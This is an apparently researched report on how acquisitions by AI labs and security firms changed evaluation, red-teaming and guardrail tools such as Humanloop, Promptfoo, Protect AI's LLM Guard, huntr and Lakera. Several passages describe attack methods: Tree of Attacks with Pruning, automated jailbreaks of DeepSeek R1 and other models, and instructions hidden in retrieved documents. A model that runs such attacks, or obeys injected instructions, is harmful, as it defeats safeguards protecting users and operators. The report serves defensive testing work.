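BusinessCloud found no sign that Humanloop's investors were unhappy. Y Combinator reposted the announcement, and Dave Grimm, a partner at the investment firm Albion, publicly congratulated the founders. That is weak evidence, since investors rarely complain in public and want founders to bring them their next company. But neither company disclosed the terms, and the critics, who were also outsiders, did not know whether Anthropic had paid the shareholders anything. Their complaint about an empty shell accurately describes what Humanloop had left, but it remains unproven that its investors did badly.

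In this argument, the founders mention customers mainly to thank them. A deal can fully repay investors and still shut down the product, so investors' and customers' interests may differ.

### What the team has built since

As far as is known, Anthropic has not publicly credited any product to the former Humanloop team. Its developer platform has grown a good deal since they arrived, and they may well have contributed, but outsiders cannot tell which parts they worked on.

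Anthropic mostly does not seem to offer what Humanloop's customers lost, judging by its January 2026 guide to evaluating agents. The guide ends with a list of tools that customers might use (Harbor, Braintrust, LangSmith, Langfuse and Arize's two products), none of which is Anthropic's. Four Anthropic employees wrote the guide, none of them a Humanloop founder, and they thanked PromptLayer among the companies they had learned from.

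Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents* introduced a hosted service on which developers build and run agents. The service supplies infrastructure such as memory, permissions and scheduling. Humanloop, by contrast, helped companies decide whether an application was good enough to release, whichever lab had made the model.

The closest thing to a replacement came in October 2026, 13 months after Humanloop closed. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announced a public beta feature that lets developers send a record of each step their agents take to other companies' tools, including Braintrust, Langfuse and LangSmith. There they can turn real interactions into tests, much as Gusto's support staff had done in Humanloop. The records use OpenTelemetry, a shared technical standard, so customers can view data from Claude and rival models together.

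This is fairly good for model-neutrality, because a customer who keeps its tests in an independent tool can change models without asking Anthropic. Anthropic has been less willing to help customers switch. According to Sequoia Capital's *Anthropic’s Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang*, Lesse and Jiang, who lead Anthropic's developer platform, favour open standards that help Claude work with other companies' agents, but they do not want the platform to route requests among different labs' models. Filevine had used Humanloop to compare models and pick the best for each task, and a company that wants to do that today has to look outside Anthropic.

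### How other labs' purchases compare

Humanloop's customers got more notice than customers of some other tools that labs bought, but less than those of Neptune, which OpenAI bought at the end of 2025. The tools in the table are for developers and are not safety tools such as guardrails or red-teaming products. Humanloop comes closest, because companies used it to stop bad releases.

| Tool | Buyer | What it did | Notice before closing | What became of it |
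|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanloop | Anthropic (people only) | Tested and logged AI applications | 53 days | Closed; data deleted |
| Neptune | OpenAI | Tracked the training of AI models | 93 days | Hosted service closed |
| Vercept | Anthropic | Operated a user's computer | 30 days | Desktop application closed |
| Stainless | Anthropic | Generated code libraries for APIs | None for new customers | Hosted products winding down; customers keep the generated code |

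Researchers used Neptune to watch a model's measurements while it trained and to compare training runs. Neptune had more than 60,000 users, according to its website, and some of them worked at OpenAI, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported on 3 December. Neptune announced a three-month transition for its hosted service and had account managers make separate arrangements with customers who ran the software themselves. The hosted service closed at noon UTC on 6 March 2026. Neptune's *Service shutdown overview* told users that they could no longer log in or export anything.

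Even a three-month deadline can be tight. Neptune was still adding to its export instructions on 11 February, with 23 days left, when it published a guide to exporting the model registry, a customer's catalogue of trained models. According to Neptune's *Press Kit*, the team would keep making tools to monitor, debug and evaluate advanced models, but inside OpenAI.

Stainless's shutdown began the most abruptly. The company generated SDKs, the code libraries that let programmers use a company's API from their own language, and had produced all of Anthropic's official ones. Anthropic (2026) announced the purchase on 18 May and noted that hundreds of companies relied on Stainless, but did not mention that the service would end. Stainless announced that itself, stopped accepting new customers, projects and SDKs the same day, and sent existing customers to a page about moving to other options.

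Stainless's customers were better off than Humanloop's in one respect. They owned the libraries they had already generated and could modify them freely, so their software kept working. But somebody still has to update a library when the API changes. Scalar's *We wrote up the Stainless wind-down* (2026) found three months later that teams were mainly worried about breaking their own users' programs. A Stainless configuration file determines what each command in the library is called, and if a new generator picks different names, code that uses the old ones stops working. Scalar wants these customers, but the problem it describes is real. Humanloop's customers had a similar problem with their evaluators, in that they could keep their data, but the choices they had made in one supplier's format were harder to move.

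OpenAI was already using Neptune when it bought the company, and Anthropic was already using Stainless when it bought that one. Being a lab's trusted supplier therefore did not protect the supplier's other customers, and may have attracted the lab to the supplier.

OpenAI planned to close some of the other developer tools it bought and keep others running. Rockset, a database company it bought in June 2024, said it would gradually move its customers off the product. Context.ai, which made evaluation and analytics tools, said it would wind down its products when its team joined OpenAI in April 2025. In September 2025, OpenAI bought Statsig, which lets companies test product changes on some of their users. OpenAI said Statsig would keep operating from Seattle and serving its customers, and made a similar promise about Promptfoo in March 2026. OpenAI bought Statsig and Promptfoo as whole companies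 and wanted to continue their businesses, whereas Anthropic never owned Humanloop's business.

A tool that stays available after an acquisition can still lose access to models from its new owner's rivals. SpaceX, which also develops AI models, bought Cursor, a popular AI coding program. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says OpenAI was not confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, citing earlier broken contracts by Elon Musk's companies. OpenAI also competes with SpaceX, so customers can reasonably wonder how much that influenced the decision. The proposed date gave developers 76 days, the longest notice the contract allowed, to find another way to use OpenAI's models or to stop using Cursor.

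## Has Promptfoo stayed open and neutral under OpenAI?

On 9 November 2026, eight months after OpenAI announced it was buying Promptfoo, the tool was still free under the same licence, its developers were still improving the code, and it still worked with models from OpenAI's competitors. Users have less protection where the tool depends on Promptfoo's own servers, which now belong to OpenAI.

Many companies have a stake in whether Promptfoo stays open and neutral. *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, by founders Webster and D'Angelo, reports that more than 350,000 developers had used the tool, as had teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that just over 30 Fortune 500 companies used the paid version in July 2025. The two counts are eight months apart, but they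 suggest that most of the Fortune 500 companies using Promptfoo use the free version.

### How Promptfoo works

A developer lists the prompts, models, and test cases in a short text configuration file. Each test case has an input and one or more conditions that the answer must meet. When the developer runs a command, Promptfoo sends every test case to every model with every prompt, checks the answers, and shows the results side by side with each model's response time.

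In *Promptfoo*, Cankurt gives a small example that compares an OpenAI model with an Anthropic one. Each model is told to answer as a helpful assistant in one prompt and as an expert in the other. With each prompt, it is asked to name the capital of France and to explain quantum computing in simple terms. This produces eight answers, four from each model. Promptfoo checks whether the answers to the first question contain the word "Paris", and a language model grades whether someone without technical training could understand the answers to the second. If Anthropic's model passes all four of its tests and OpenAI's passes three, the developer can open the failed answer and see what went wrong.

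Who owns Promptfoo makes little difference to the first check, because anyone can confirm that a word appears in an answer. But the check is crude and would pass the answer "The capital is not Paris." A language model can judge subtler qualities, but it may give higher scores to answers written in the style of its own lab's models. A developer comparing two labs' models should therefore find out which model is judging and, ideally, repeat the test with a different judge.

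In red-teaming mode, the developer describes what the application is for, specifies how Promptfoo can reach it, and picks the kinds of weakness to look for and the methods of attack. Promptfoo then generates attacks to suit the description, so the developer doesn't have to write the tests. In Cankurt's example, an assistant for travellers on a tight budget, these include attempts to make the assistant promise something it has no authority to offer. According to The Next Web, Promptfoo records each successful attack, analyses why it worked, and uses the result to refine the next one. The developer gets a report that sorts the weaknesses by type and severity.

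### What depends on Promptfoo's servers

Promptfoo advertises that evaluations run entirely on the user's machine and that prompts never leave it. That is true only if the model runs there too, because testing a model on Anthropic's servers means sending Anthropic the prompt. Promptfoo itself doesn't need a copy for ordinary tests. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, it stores results on the user's machine by default, but prompts and answers may leave the machine when someone shares results or uses a feature that Promptfoo hosts.

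Red teaming relies more on those hosted features. Users can supply their own model to write many of the attacks, but Promptfoo's *Inference limit* lists groups of tests that work only through Promptfoo's servers. These include tests for bias, bad medical and financial advice, and some kinds of harmful content. One likely reason is that ordinary commercial models refuse to write harmful test prompts, so Promptfoo has to run models that will.

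| Task | Where it happens | Can users avoid Promptfoo's servers? |
|---|---|---|
| Running ordinary tests and storing the results | The user's machine, which contacts the models under test | Yes |
| Writing many of the red-team tests | Promptfoo's servers, or a model the user supplies | Yes |
| Writing red-team tests for bias, medical and financial advice, and some harmful content | Promptfoo's servers | Only with the paid On-Premise version |
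| Sharing results through Promptfoo's cloud service | Promptfoo's servers | Yes, by not sharing them there |
| Collecting usage statistics | The user's machine sends them to Promptfoo | Yes, by changing a setting |

The usage statistics record which commands people run and which types of check they use. They also include the email addresses of signed-in users. They leave out prompts, answers, test cases and complete configuration files, according to Promptfoo's *Telemetry*. A 2025 copy of the documentation on DagsHub lists settings that stop the program from contacting any outside server, but those settings also disable the tests that Promptfoo writes remotely.

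The On-Premise version removes that trade-off. According to Promptfoo's *Data handling*, it can run every kind of test inside a customer's own network and send nothing out. A company that wants the full set of red-team tests without contacting an OpenAI-owned server therefore has to pay OpenAI's subsidiary for that version.

Some customers have good reason to want this. Promptfoo told users in its privacy notice of 13 March 2026 that the red-teaming feature sends prompts to its servers. Attacks tailored to an application also reveal something about what it does. A business that competes with OpenAI, or builds its products on a rival's models, may not want OpenAI to have that information, even if OpenAI never misuses it.

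### The promises of March 2026

OpenAI and Promptfoo's founders made four promises when they announced the deal. OpenAI (2026) committed itself to continuing to develop the open-source project. The Next Web reported that OpenAI also promised, in a post on X, that Promptfoo would keep its licence and existing customers would still get service. The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, promised to support "a diverse range of providers and models". None of these statements set a minimum period or gave users a remedy if OpenAI changed its mind.

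OpenAI has kept its promise to keep Promptfoo open source. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), using GitHub data from 9 November, lists Promptfoo under the MIT licence, the same permissive open-source licence it used before the sale.

Work on the free program has continued too. Snyk's *promptfoo vulnerabilities* dates version 0.121.1 to the day of the announcement and version 0.121.3 to 24 March. Ecosyste.ms, which catalogues open-source software, recorded version 0.121.13 on 28 May. Agent Security Index found version 0.125.1, from 25 October, and a code change on 9 November. These dates show that the project wasn't abandoned, but not how much of the work went into features that free users wanted.

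Changes to Promptfoo have become harder to follow for people who do not read code. Until January 2026, its staff published a monthly summary of new features, grouped by subject. In July, January's summary was still the latest in Promptfoo's *Release Notes*. The full list of changes is still public on GitHub, but checking whether OpenAI's rivals still get equal treatment now takes more effort.

As a baseline for that check, the old summaries show that Promptfoo added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, when it was still independent. Cankurt lists several updates from after the sale. Version 0.121.6 added Claude Opus 4.7, and version 0.121.9 added GPT-5.5. The next version brought Promptfoo up to date with Anthropic's toolkit for building agents and improved support for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running many companies' models.

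These updates are good evidence that the team did not start favouring OpenAI as soon as the deal closed. However, their version numbers date them all to between late March and late May, the first months under OpenAI, when a new owner has the most reason to reassure users. In September, Promptfoo's *LLM security and testing for teams of all sizes* still listed every model provider in the free plan, and in November Cankurt still listed Anthropic, Google and Amazon among the supported companies. But these lists do not show how soon Promptfoo adds each company's new models. A growing delay in adding Anthropic's or Google's models would be an early sign of favouritism.

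Two design features limit the harm such a delay could do. Users can connect Promptfoo to almost any model themselves by describing how to send it a request, so they don't have to wait for official support. They also use their own access keys, the codes that identify them to each lab. Because they deal with Anthropic directly, Anthropic could not cut them off merely by ending a supply contract with Promptfoo. This makes Promptfoo less vulnerable than Cursor, the coding program that OpenAI intended to stop supplying with models after SpaceX bought it.

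The fourth promise, service for existing customers, is the hardest to check from outside. In September, Promptfoo still sold its Enterprise and On-Premise versions as separate products, with priority support and guaranteed service levels. That helps customers who don't want to adopt Frontier, OpenAI's agent platform. But Promptfoo negotiates each price privately, so outsiders cannot tell whether customers pay more than before or how long their contracts run.

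Promptfoo's free plan allows up to 10,000 red-team probes a month. A probe is one request to the system being tested, so a team that tests its product daily with 500 probes would reach the limit in 20 days. The limit applies even when users supply the model that writes the attacks. Promptfoo attributes the limit to the cost of running models to write and grade tests, but this explains the limit better for tests that use Promptfoo's servers than for tests that don't.

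### OpenAI closes its own evaluation product

On 3 June 2026, less than three months after buying Promptfoo, OpenAI announced that it would close Evals, its own evaluation service, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. Developers used Evals to store test cases and scoring rules on OpenAI's platform, run the tests there and read the results on a dashboard. Evals could test other companies' models, but only those that accepted requests in OpenAI's format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases Evals API for systematic prompt testing*.

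According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, existing tests would become read-only on 31 October, and the dashboard and API would shut down on 30 November. Customers could still change their tests for 150 days and had 180 days before the service closed, compared with 53 days for Humanloop's customers.

Moving to Promptfoo still took work. OpenAI (2026) told developers in its migration guide how to copy their prompts, test cases and scoring rules into a Promptfoo configuration file by hand, without relying on an export tool. As with Humanloop, a rebuilt scoring rule might score the same answer differently, so OpenAI advised developers to check each rule before relying on it, especially if it used a language model as the judge.

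Teams that missed the deadline risked releasing new versions that they wrongly believed they had tested. This could happen if their release process was set up to run tests in Evals automatically. Gonzales (2026), in *OpenAI Evals Shutdown*, pointed out that a test that never runs can be harder to notice than one that fails, particularly if the release process still gives its approval.

OpenAI probably closed Evals partly because it had bought something better in Promptfoo, but it was also closing other developer products. On the same day, it gave notice that on 30 November it would also close Agent Builder, a tool for assembling agents, and its service for storing reusable prompts. It might have dropped Evals even if it had never bought Promptfoo.

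OpenAI now relies on Promptfoo. It has sent its own customers to Promptfoo, and letting the program decay would annoy developers who pay for OpenAI's models. OpenAI's self-interest is a stronger reason to expect Promptfoo to survive than anything the company promised in March.

It is a much weaker reason to expect Promptfoo to stay neutral. Most developers who used Evals were presumably testing OpenAI's models, so they would hardly notice if support for Claude or Gemini fell behind. Promptfoo could still replace Evals for most of them even if it worked well only with OpenAI's models.

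For now, though, the move has made these developers less dependent on OpenAI. They used to keep their tests on its platform, but with Promptfoo they keep them in a file alongside their own code and can try a rival's model by changing a line or two. OpenAI's decision to recommend Promptfoo suggests that its main aim was not to tie developers to its own models.

OpenAI could also favour its own customers by adding features for them. Its migration guide suggests a plugin that lets Codex, its coding agent, write and maintain Promptfoo tests. The plugin is useful and takes nothing away from people who use other coding agents. But if OpenAI kept adding such features only for its own products, Promptfoo could support every lab's models and still be noticeably better for OpenAI's customers.

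### What the MIT licence secures

The MIT licence protects users from some of these possibilities. Its standard text, which the unrelated project promptprep reproduces in its *License* (2025), lets anyone use, copy, change, distribute and sell the software free of charge. The main condition is that copies include the copyright notice and the licence. The text has no end date and no clause that lets the owner cancel it. If OpenAI stopped publishing the code, people could keep using version 0.125.1, or fork it, indefinitely.

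The code OpenAI has already published stays open under its licence, but OpenAI could release a later version on stricter terms or put its best new features only into Frontier. The licence also lets any company build the code into closed-source products, so rivals such as Anthropic or Google could build a product on Promptfoo without asking OpenAI.

The licence lets others copy Promptfoo's program but doesn't give them the right to use its hosted services. A fork could run ordinary tests from its first day and red-team with models that its users supplied. But its developers would need to build and pay for a replacement for the tests that Promptfoo generates remotely, including those for bias and medical advice.

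The licence does not grant rights to the Promptfoo name either, so a fork would probably need a new one. Developers install Promptfoo by typing its name into a program that fetches the latest version, and OpenAI controls what they receive. To move them to a fork, its maintainers would have to persuade each developer to install it under a different name.

OpenAI also decides which weaknesses the official version tests for, although outsiders can propose new tests. Some open-source projects publish rules on who makes these decisions, but Ecosyste.ms found no such governance file in Promptfoo's repository in mid-2026. Without published rules, contributors have no formal way to overrule OpenAI, though they can still publish a rejected test in their own version.

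Cankurt counts 2,663 forks of Promptfoo on GitHub, but few of them may be independent alternatives, because GitHub counts any copy as a fork, including those people make to suggest a single correction. The front page of one copy from August still describes Promptfoo as part of OpenAI, which suggests that its owner was not trying to start an independent project. Promptfoo had a staff of 23 before the sale, and a serious fork would need at least a few full-time engineers to add new models, fix security flaws and keep up with new attacks. The licence provides the software "as is", without a warranty, and doesn't require anyone to do or pay for that work.

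### What worries users

Most public worries are about what OpenAI might do later rather than what it has done. The Next Web noted that developers, including teams at Anthropic and Google, had adopted Promptfoo on the understanding that it belonged to no single vendor. It singled out the promise about the licence as the one to watch. That promise is easy to check, but OpenAI could keep it while moving most of its effort into Frontier.

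OpenAI and the founders announced in March that the open-source project would continue, so Cankurt went a little too far in November by still describing its future as unclear. But OpenAI and the founders had not explained how much they would invest in the free program, or what would happen if its needs conflicted with Frontier's.

Ganglani (2026), in *LLM Eval Frameworks Compared*, objected that OpenAI was promoting a new way to measure AI while owning a major tool for the existing ways. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that the industry measure progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Ganglani advised developers to consider Promptfoo's neutrality when choosing a tool.

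The advice is sensible, but Pachocki's proposal is a weak reason to follow it. As Ganglani also explains, perplexity describes the underlying model, while Promptfoo tests whether an application does its job. Even if a lab published its perplexity figures, developers would need Promptfoo or a similar tool just as much. Promptfoo's updates for rival models are better evidence of neutrality than OpenAI's opinions about measurement.

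The founders, Webster and D'Angelo, answered some of these worries in their announcement. They wrote that they would maintain the free program as a tool "for any AI model or application", because real teams use models from several companies. They also argued that OpenAI would give them more resources and access to research on how models work internally. That access could well improve their tests, but they would presumably learn far more about OpenAI's models than about anyone else's. Promptfoo might then become better at finding weaknesses in OpenAI's models than in its rivals', an unusual bias that would be useful to OpenAI's customers. The founders did not say in the announcement whether Promptfoo's staff would be free to publicise what they found.

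## What became of the tools that security companies bought?

Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Check Point kept selling the tools they acquired with Robust Intelligence, Protect AI and Lakera, but under new names and as parts of larger platforms. Palo Alto Networks stopped work on one of the best-known free guardrails and closed a programme that paid people to find bugs in open-source software, while Cisco added a check for malicious AI models to a free antivirus engine.

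| Startup | Product | What it did | What it became |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Automated tests and AI Firewall | Red teaming and guardrails | Part of Cisco AI Defense |
| Protect AI | Guardian | Scanned model files | AI Supply Chain Security, in Prisma AIRS |
| Protect AI | Recon | Red teaming | AI Red Teaming, in Prisma AIRS |
| Protect AI | Layer | Filtered malicious prompts | Part of Prisma AIRS |
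| Lakera | Lakera Red | Red teaming | Check Point AI Red Teaming |
| Lakera | Lakera Guard | Guardrail | Part of Check Point AI Agent Security |
| Fiddler | Fiddler | Observability, evaluation and guardrails | Falcon Observe (planned) |

### Robust Intelligence at Cisco

Robust Intelligence sold automated attacks on AI models and a guardrail called AI Firewall. In 2023, its researchers and colleagues at Yale University published a method of automating such attacks, called Tree of Attacks with Pruning. One language model writes several versions of a prompt meant to get past the target's safety rules. A second model discards off-topic versions and scores the target's answers to the rest. The first model then rewrites the most promising prompts, and the cycle repeats until one works or the attempts run out. The method doesn't need access to the target's internals, so it can test any lab's model.

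Cisco announced AI Defense in January 2025, about five months after it agreed to buy Robust Intelligence. The product combined the tests and the guardrail with a way to find the AI applications in use inside a company, and Cisco presented it as part of its wider security platform. Cisco bought all of Robust Intelligence, so existing contracts would normally have continued. Yaron Singer, who co-founded and ran the startup, stayed on, and in 2025 he was leading Foundation AI, a Cisco research group that grew out of the purchase.

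The team's best-known publication under Cisco came later that January. It tested R1, an open model that reasons step by step before it answers, which the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek had just released. Researchers from the former startup and the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that models should refuse, on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. They then used an automated attack to try to get a harmful answer to each, and the whole test cost less than $50.

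DeepSeek's R1 blocked none of the 50 attacks. The attacks succeeded 26% of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview, 36% against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 96% against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. With only 50 attacks, R1's true blocking rate could have been as high as about 6%, and its result differed from Llama's by just two prompts. The headlines about DeepSeek therefore applied almost equally to Meta's model. Cisco's researchers had good reason to publish, because Cisco owned none of the models they criticised and had just launched a product to protect companies from the failures they found.

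In April 2025 Foundation AI released Foundation-Sec-8B, a language model that anyone could download and run on their own computers. It was trained on cybersecurity texts and helps security analysts with their existing work, such as sorting alerts. The model is useful to the public, but it applies AI to security, whereas Robust Intelligence had made tools to test and protect AI systems.

The ClamAV antivirus engine is closer to the startup's original purpose. After working with Hugging Face, Cisco announced that ClamAV could now detect malicious code in common types of model file, including Python's pickle format. The scan takes milliseconds and is free for all ClamAV users. Cisco also said that ClamAV was the only antivirus engine detecting malicious models on both Hugging Face and VirusTotal, a website that runs many antivirus engines on suspicious files people upload.

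### Protect AI at Palo Alto Networks

When a company's developers requested a model from a public website, Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, checked the file for hidden malware before the download went through, according to Axios' *New tool will scan AI models for malware* (2024). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Protect AI also sold Recon, which tested AI systems before release with a library of 450 simulated attacks, and Layer, which filtered malicious prompts once the systems were in use.

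Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Protect AI in July 2025 and took about three months to absorb the products into Prisma AIRS, its platform for securing AI. *Prisma AIRS 2.0 Is Powering the Next Wave of Secure AI Innovation* (Swanson, 2025) announced on 28 October that version 2.0 completed the integration. Within the platform, AI Model Security replaced Guardian, and AI Red Teaming replaced Recon.

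Development seems to have continued. By October 2025 the red-teaming product could run more than 500 attacks, tailored to the system under test. The model scanner covered over 20 file formats then and more than 35 by July 2026, when Palo Alto Networks was selling it as AI Supply Chain Security. By July it also scanned agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that teach an agent a new task. Vendors choose how to count formats and attacks, so the totals are only a rough guide, but scanning skills is a new capability that addresses a newer threat.

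It is harder to say whether Guardian's successor is still a standalone product. Swanson told customers to buy Prisma AIRS with the credits they use for Palo Alto Networks' software firewalls. The company's finance chief, Dipak Golechha, also counts Prisma AIRS revenue as part of the software firewall business, according to the 18 November earnings call (Palo Alto Networks, 2026). But a business without those firewalls may still be able to buy credits and spend them all on Prisma AIRS.

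Customers can probably also buy just one part of the platform. In Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive Nikesh Arora said that most of the largest Prisma AIRS deals now included several modules, which implies that some customers buy fewer. A company that only wants to scan model files can probably still buy just that, but it has to go through a firewall company's sales process and pay its prices.

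The buyer's general rules on withdrawing products gave existing customers some protection. Palo Alto Networks' *End-of-Life Policy*, as it stood in 2024, promises only "commercially reasonable efforts" to give six months' notice before the company stops selling a cloud service. The company then runs the service until each customer's subscription ends and helps with migration for another six months. Humanloop's customers lost their service after 53 days, even if they had paid for longer. Palo Alto Networks' policy would cover a Protect AI service only if the company treated that service as one of its own.

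Ian Swanson, Protect AI's co-founder and chief executive, became vice-president for AI security products at the buyer, Palo Alto Networks. The company's *Ian Swanson* page still listed him in that job in September 2026. He wrote the October 2025 announcement. GeekWire names his co-founders as Badar Ahmed and Daryan Dehghanpisheh. Before the sale closed, Verdict reported that all the founders and employees were expected to join Palo Alto Networks.

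### LLM Guard and ModelScan

Protect AI gave away LLM Guard, a guardrail, and ModelScan, a scanner for model files. Both did smaller versions of the jobs its paid products did. Palo Alto Networks has treated the two differently.

According to Cankurt's *LLM Guard*, the tool has 15 scanners for text going into a model and 20 for text coming out. If a customer types a name and credit card number into a company's chatbot, one scanner replaces both with placeholders and stores the real values in a "vault". Others score the message for abuse and prompt injection, and the application can refuse it if a score is too high. The model receives only the placeholders. Another scanner then restores the real name and number in the model's answer, and a further one checks the answer for sensitive information that should not be there.

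LLM Guard does all of this on the user's own machines, and it works with any lab's model because it only reads text. A company that, like Dropbox, required that no prompt leave its network could use it for free, but it added delay and needed upkeep. Each scanner that relied on a language model added between a tenth of a second and several seconds, according to *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a guide published by Grepture, which sells a competing product.

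The last version of LLM Guard, 0.3.16, came out in May 2025, a few weeks after Palo Alto Networks announced the deal and before it closed. The project's owners archived it 14 months later, on 9 July 2026, so the code is still on GitHub but nobody can change it there or report a fault. Protect AI told users that it no longer maintained the program or its detection models.

People can still install LLM Guard under its MIT licence, but it will get steadily less effective. Ben gives the example of the scanner for passwords and access keys, which recognises the formats that different services use. When a service introduces a new format, an abandoned scanner misses it. The detection models have the same weakness against new kinds of prompt injection. Ben has a product to sell to the people he is warning, but Cankurt, who reviews security tools, gives much the same advice and recommends two other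 free guardrails to new users, NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI.

PyPI's *llm-guardrails-maintained* page offers a fork of LLM Guard, published from one person's GitHub account, and describes it as actively maintained. Keeping up with attackers would be harder than updating the code, because it would require collecting new examples of prompt injection and retraining the models on them. That is a lot of work for one volunteer.

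ModelScan has fared better. It searches model files in several formats, including pickle, for code that would run when someone opened them, without opening the files normally. TrustThink's *ModelScan* (2026) dates version 0.8.7 to 10 September 2025, after the sale had closed, and version 0.8.8 was out by April 2026. A copy of Protect AI's GitHub page shows that the repository was last updated on 18 February 2026 and was still under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

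The most likely reason for the difference is that Palo Alto Networks still needs ModelScan. Protect AI built Guardian on top of it, adding features such as access controls and rules about which models a company allows, according to Cankurt's *Protect AI Guardian*. Work on the free scanner can therefore improve the paid one. LLM Guard did for free a job that Prisma AIRS also does. But Palo Alto Networks may have had too few engineers for both, and work on LLM Guard could have slowed down even without a sale. Still, it makes sense for users of a startup's free software to check whether its paid product depends on the same code.

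### The end of huntr's bug bounties

Protect AI also ran huntr, a website that paid people to report security flaws in open-source AI software. Huntr passed the reports to the volunteers or companies who maintained the software, and finders received a bounty if their reports were valid. About 18,000 people had joined by October 2025, according to Swanson. People who had never heard of huntr also benefited, because the maintainers fixed flaws in widely used programs.

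Huntr stopped accepting these reports on 30 June 2026 and froze the programme on 31 July. It said it would process as many waiting reports as it could before the freeze, then keep the rest private and pay nothing for them. Maintainers and researchers could read their old reports until 30 August, but huntr did not guarantee that it would keep the data beyond October. It advised maintainers to set up another way of receiving reports, such as GitHub's.

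Some of the reports left in the queue may have described real flaws. Keeping them private stops attackers from reading them, but a flaw can then stay in a widely used program unless the person who found it tells the maintainers directly, without receiving a bounty.

Huntr now runs contests, launched on 12 June, instead of paying bounties. Contestants attack an AI agent that huntr has built, such as a stockbroker's assistant or a medical triage bot, and try to make it break its rules. Software checks immediately whether an attack worked, and the top contestants on the leaderboard win cash. Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* argues that this spares researchers paperwork, months of waiting and disputes over how serious a flaw is.

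Huntr also said that it wanted to relieve maintainers of the burden of sorting through reports, and there is independent evidence of that burden. The Apache Software Foundation, which looks after hundreds of open-source projects, had already refused to take any more reports from the site. In *huntr.com discontinued*, the foundation complained that the number of reports had risen sharply while their quality had fallen sharply, that many people were writing them with language models, and that those from huntr were especially "sloppy". A bounty programme that attracts thousands of machine-written reports can take up more of maintainers' time than it saves, whoever owns it.

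Apache had two other complaints that an owner could have fixed. Huntr had no good software interface for managing reports, and it never replied when Apache told it about the decision. Apache's notice is undated, so these problems may predate the sale, but Palo Alto Networks had most of a year to fix the programme and closed it instead.

Huntr kept the programmes that help its new owner, Palo Alto Networks, and ended the one whose results went mainly to other people's software. It still pays for flaws in model file formats, the kind that Palo Alto Networks' commercial scanner looks for. In March 2026 the rewards went up to $1,500 for pickle files and $3,000 for other formats, according to Huntr's *New top bounty* announcement. It also still runs contests in which people attack mock agents, which show Palo Alto Networks how to defend customers' real ones. Huntr described its purpose under Palo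 Alto Networks as strengthening the defences in Prisma AIRS.

Even the surviving programme now looks less likely to last. In June, Huntr promised the community ample notice before any change to the model-file programme and said it would process every pending report first. By August it had removed both promises from the same page, where it now said that the programme was "staying put whilst we see the results of the launch".

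### Lakera at Check Point

Lakera Guard checks both what users type and what an AI system retrieves while it works, such as documents from a company's files and the output of outside tools, according to Check Point's announcement of the purchase. An attacker who cannot reach the chatbot can hide instructions in a document that the system may later read, and a guardrail that checked only users' messages would miss the attack.

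In its announcement, Check Point (2025) says Lakera's platform catches over 98% of attacks in less than 50 milliseconds, with false alarms on fewer than 0.5% of requests. Even that rate can matter to a large customer, because a service with a million harmless requests a day would block up to 5,000 of them by mistake. These are the seller's own figures, and Dropbox's method of running each candidate against the same attacks is a better way to choose a guardrail.

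Check Point has since renamed Lakera's two main products and changed the names in its old announcement. At the time of the deal, ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* called them Lakera Red and Lakera Guard. By June 2026, the announcement on Check Point's website, still dated 16 September 2025, called them Check Point AI Red Teaming and Check Point AI Agent Security.

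AI Agent Security adds features to Lakera Guard. Lakera's *AI Agent Security Early Access* (2026) describes it as an extension of the guardrails that also finds the agents a company has built. A customer connects the services where its agents run, such as those of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Salesforce. The product then lists each agent with the tools it can use and rates the agent's risk from low to critical. The features were still in early access in June, meaning customers could try them before the full release.

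Customers can probably use the guardrail without the rest of Check Point's products. It works with Bifrost, a gateway made by another company, Maxim AI, through which a business can send all its requests to AI models. Bifrost's guide, *Check Point's AI Agent Security*, explains how to connect the two. Check Point's service checks whether each prompt or answer breaks the customer's policy, and Bifrost then blocks the text, removes the offending part or just records the problem. This setup doesn't require a Check Point firewall. A 2026 Check Point brochure, *AI Security for the Enterprise*, also lists red teaming, agent security and controls on employees' AI use as separate products.

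The technical connection does not show what Check Point charges for the guardrail alone, or whether its salespeople push customers towards the full set. Lakera's marketing now tends to promote the full set. Its *AI Agent Security Data Sheet* advertises "One platform" for employees, applications and agents, though it also says a customer can have the product running within five minutes. It quotes a digital bank with more than 115 million customers that values the product's speed and its support for Portuguese and Spanish.

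Dropbox ran Lakera Guard on its own servers in 2024, but customers may no longer be able to do that. In October 2026 Cankurt described Lakera Guard only as a cloud service with a free tier, and warned that every prompt leaves the customer's network. He may have left out a self-hosted option for large customers. But a company that needs to keep its data on its own network should check before it signs, especially now that the free alternative, LLM Guard, has no maintainer.

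Lakera was bought whole, so its customers' contracts would normally have carried over. David Haber, the chief executive, who founded Lakera with Mateo Rojas-Carulla and Matthias Kraft, welcomed the sale as a way to "accelerate and scale our mission globally".

### Gandalf and the b3 benchmark

Lakera is best known for Gandalf, a free online game. In the original version, the player tries to talk a chatbot into revealing a secret password, and each level adds a stronger defence. In a later version, Gandalf: Agent Breaker, players attack agents that can use tools.

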